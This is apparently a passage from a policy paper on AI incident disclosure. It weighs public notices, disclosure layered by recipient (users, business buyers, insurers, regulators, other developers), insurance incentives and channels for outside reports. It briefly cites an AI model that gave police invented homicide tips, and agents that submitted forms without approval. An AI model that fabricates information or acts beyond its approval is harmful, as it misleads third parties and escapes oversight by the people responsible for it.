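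It is harder to stop users from moving to a developer that discloses less. Someone who sees three notices in one chatbot and none in another will naturally think the second is safer. Suppose the first developer has two incidents per 100 million tasks, and the second has six but discloses none. Each customer who switches then faces three times the risk, so a notice that prompts more people to switch harms more of them.

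A mandate reduces this problem if it covers every company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. Each notice could link to a page that compares all developers and marks those without verified figures as "no data". Open-weight models would remain a gap, because people run them on their own computers and no company sees all the transcripts needed to calculate a rate. Regulators could still require incident notices from businesses that offer such models as a service.

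### Letting others act for users

Most bank customers never read their bank's accounts, because supervisors and deposit insurers do it for them. AI disclosure could work the same way, giving different people different amounts of detail.

| Recipient | What they would receive | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Short notices, rates and a public log | Switch, use the system less or check its work |
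| Business buyers | A technical summary and the dates affected | Restrict agents or change the default model |
| Insurers | Incident rates, losses and safeguards | Charge risky developers and customers more |
| Regulators | The full report and access to logs | Order repairs or appoint an investigator |
| Other developers | Causes and near misses, without trade secrets | Fix the same weakness |

Informing large buyers could have more effect than notifying every user. Suppose that half of the 1,000,000 users in the earlier example use the developer's model through 50 employers with 10,000 staff each. If five of those employers choose another model, 50,000 people switch, compared with 40,000 after the notice in the product. The regulator would only have to inform 50 purchasing departments, which have experts who can read a technical summary. This concentration is realistic because a few large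 buyers already provide most of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from Ramp's customers.

Insurers could use incident reports to set premiums. Hoefer argues that detailed reports would give them a better sense of which controls reduce risk. A company that let agents submit forms without approval might then pay a higher premium, which would give it a reason to change even if nobody there had read a notice. But insurance can also make customers careless, as it did the insured depositors who moved money into the failing American bank.

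Buyers care about their own data and costs, and insurers care about the losses they have agreed to cover. The Philadelphia police were not a customer of the model, and presumably no insurance policy covered them for invented homicide tips. When the harm falls on outsiders, a regulator has to act, but regulators can be slow or too close to the companies they oversee.

Developers also have a confidential channel. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It notes that details of how they had used the agreement were unclear. Outsiders can hardly rely on the agreement as a safeguard when they can't tell whether the companies are using it.

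Information should also flow to developers, because they do not notice everything. The paper on incident reporting design describes research on aircraft collisions with birds and other wildlife. One central US system received most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports and added details to another 7 per cent filed by others. An AI incident notice could include a link for customers and victims to report similar behaviour that the developer's monitoring had missed.

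A layered scheme still needs public notice, or ordinary users will be left uninformed, like the Indian cooperative bank's customers during the confidential audit. AI users would be harmed somewhat differently, since a business that leaves early takes nothing from those who remain, but they would keep giving agents access that better-informed customers had already withdrawn. Business buyers and insurers should therefore get more detail than the public, but not get the basic facts any earlier.
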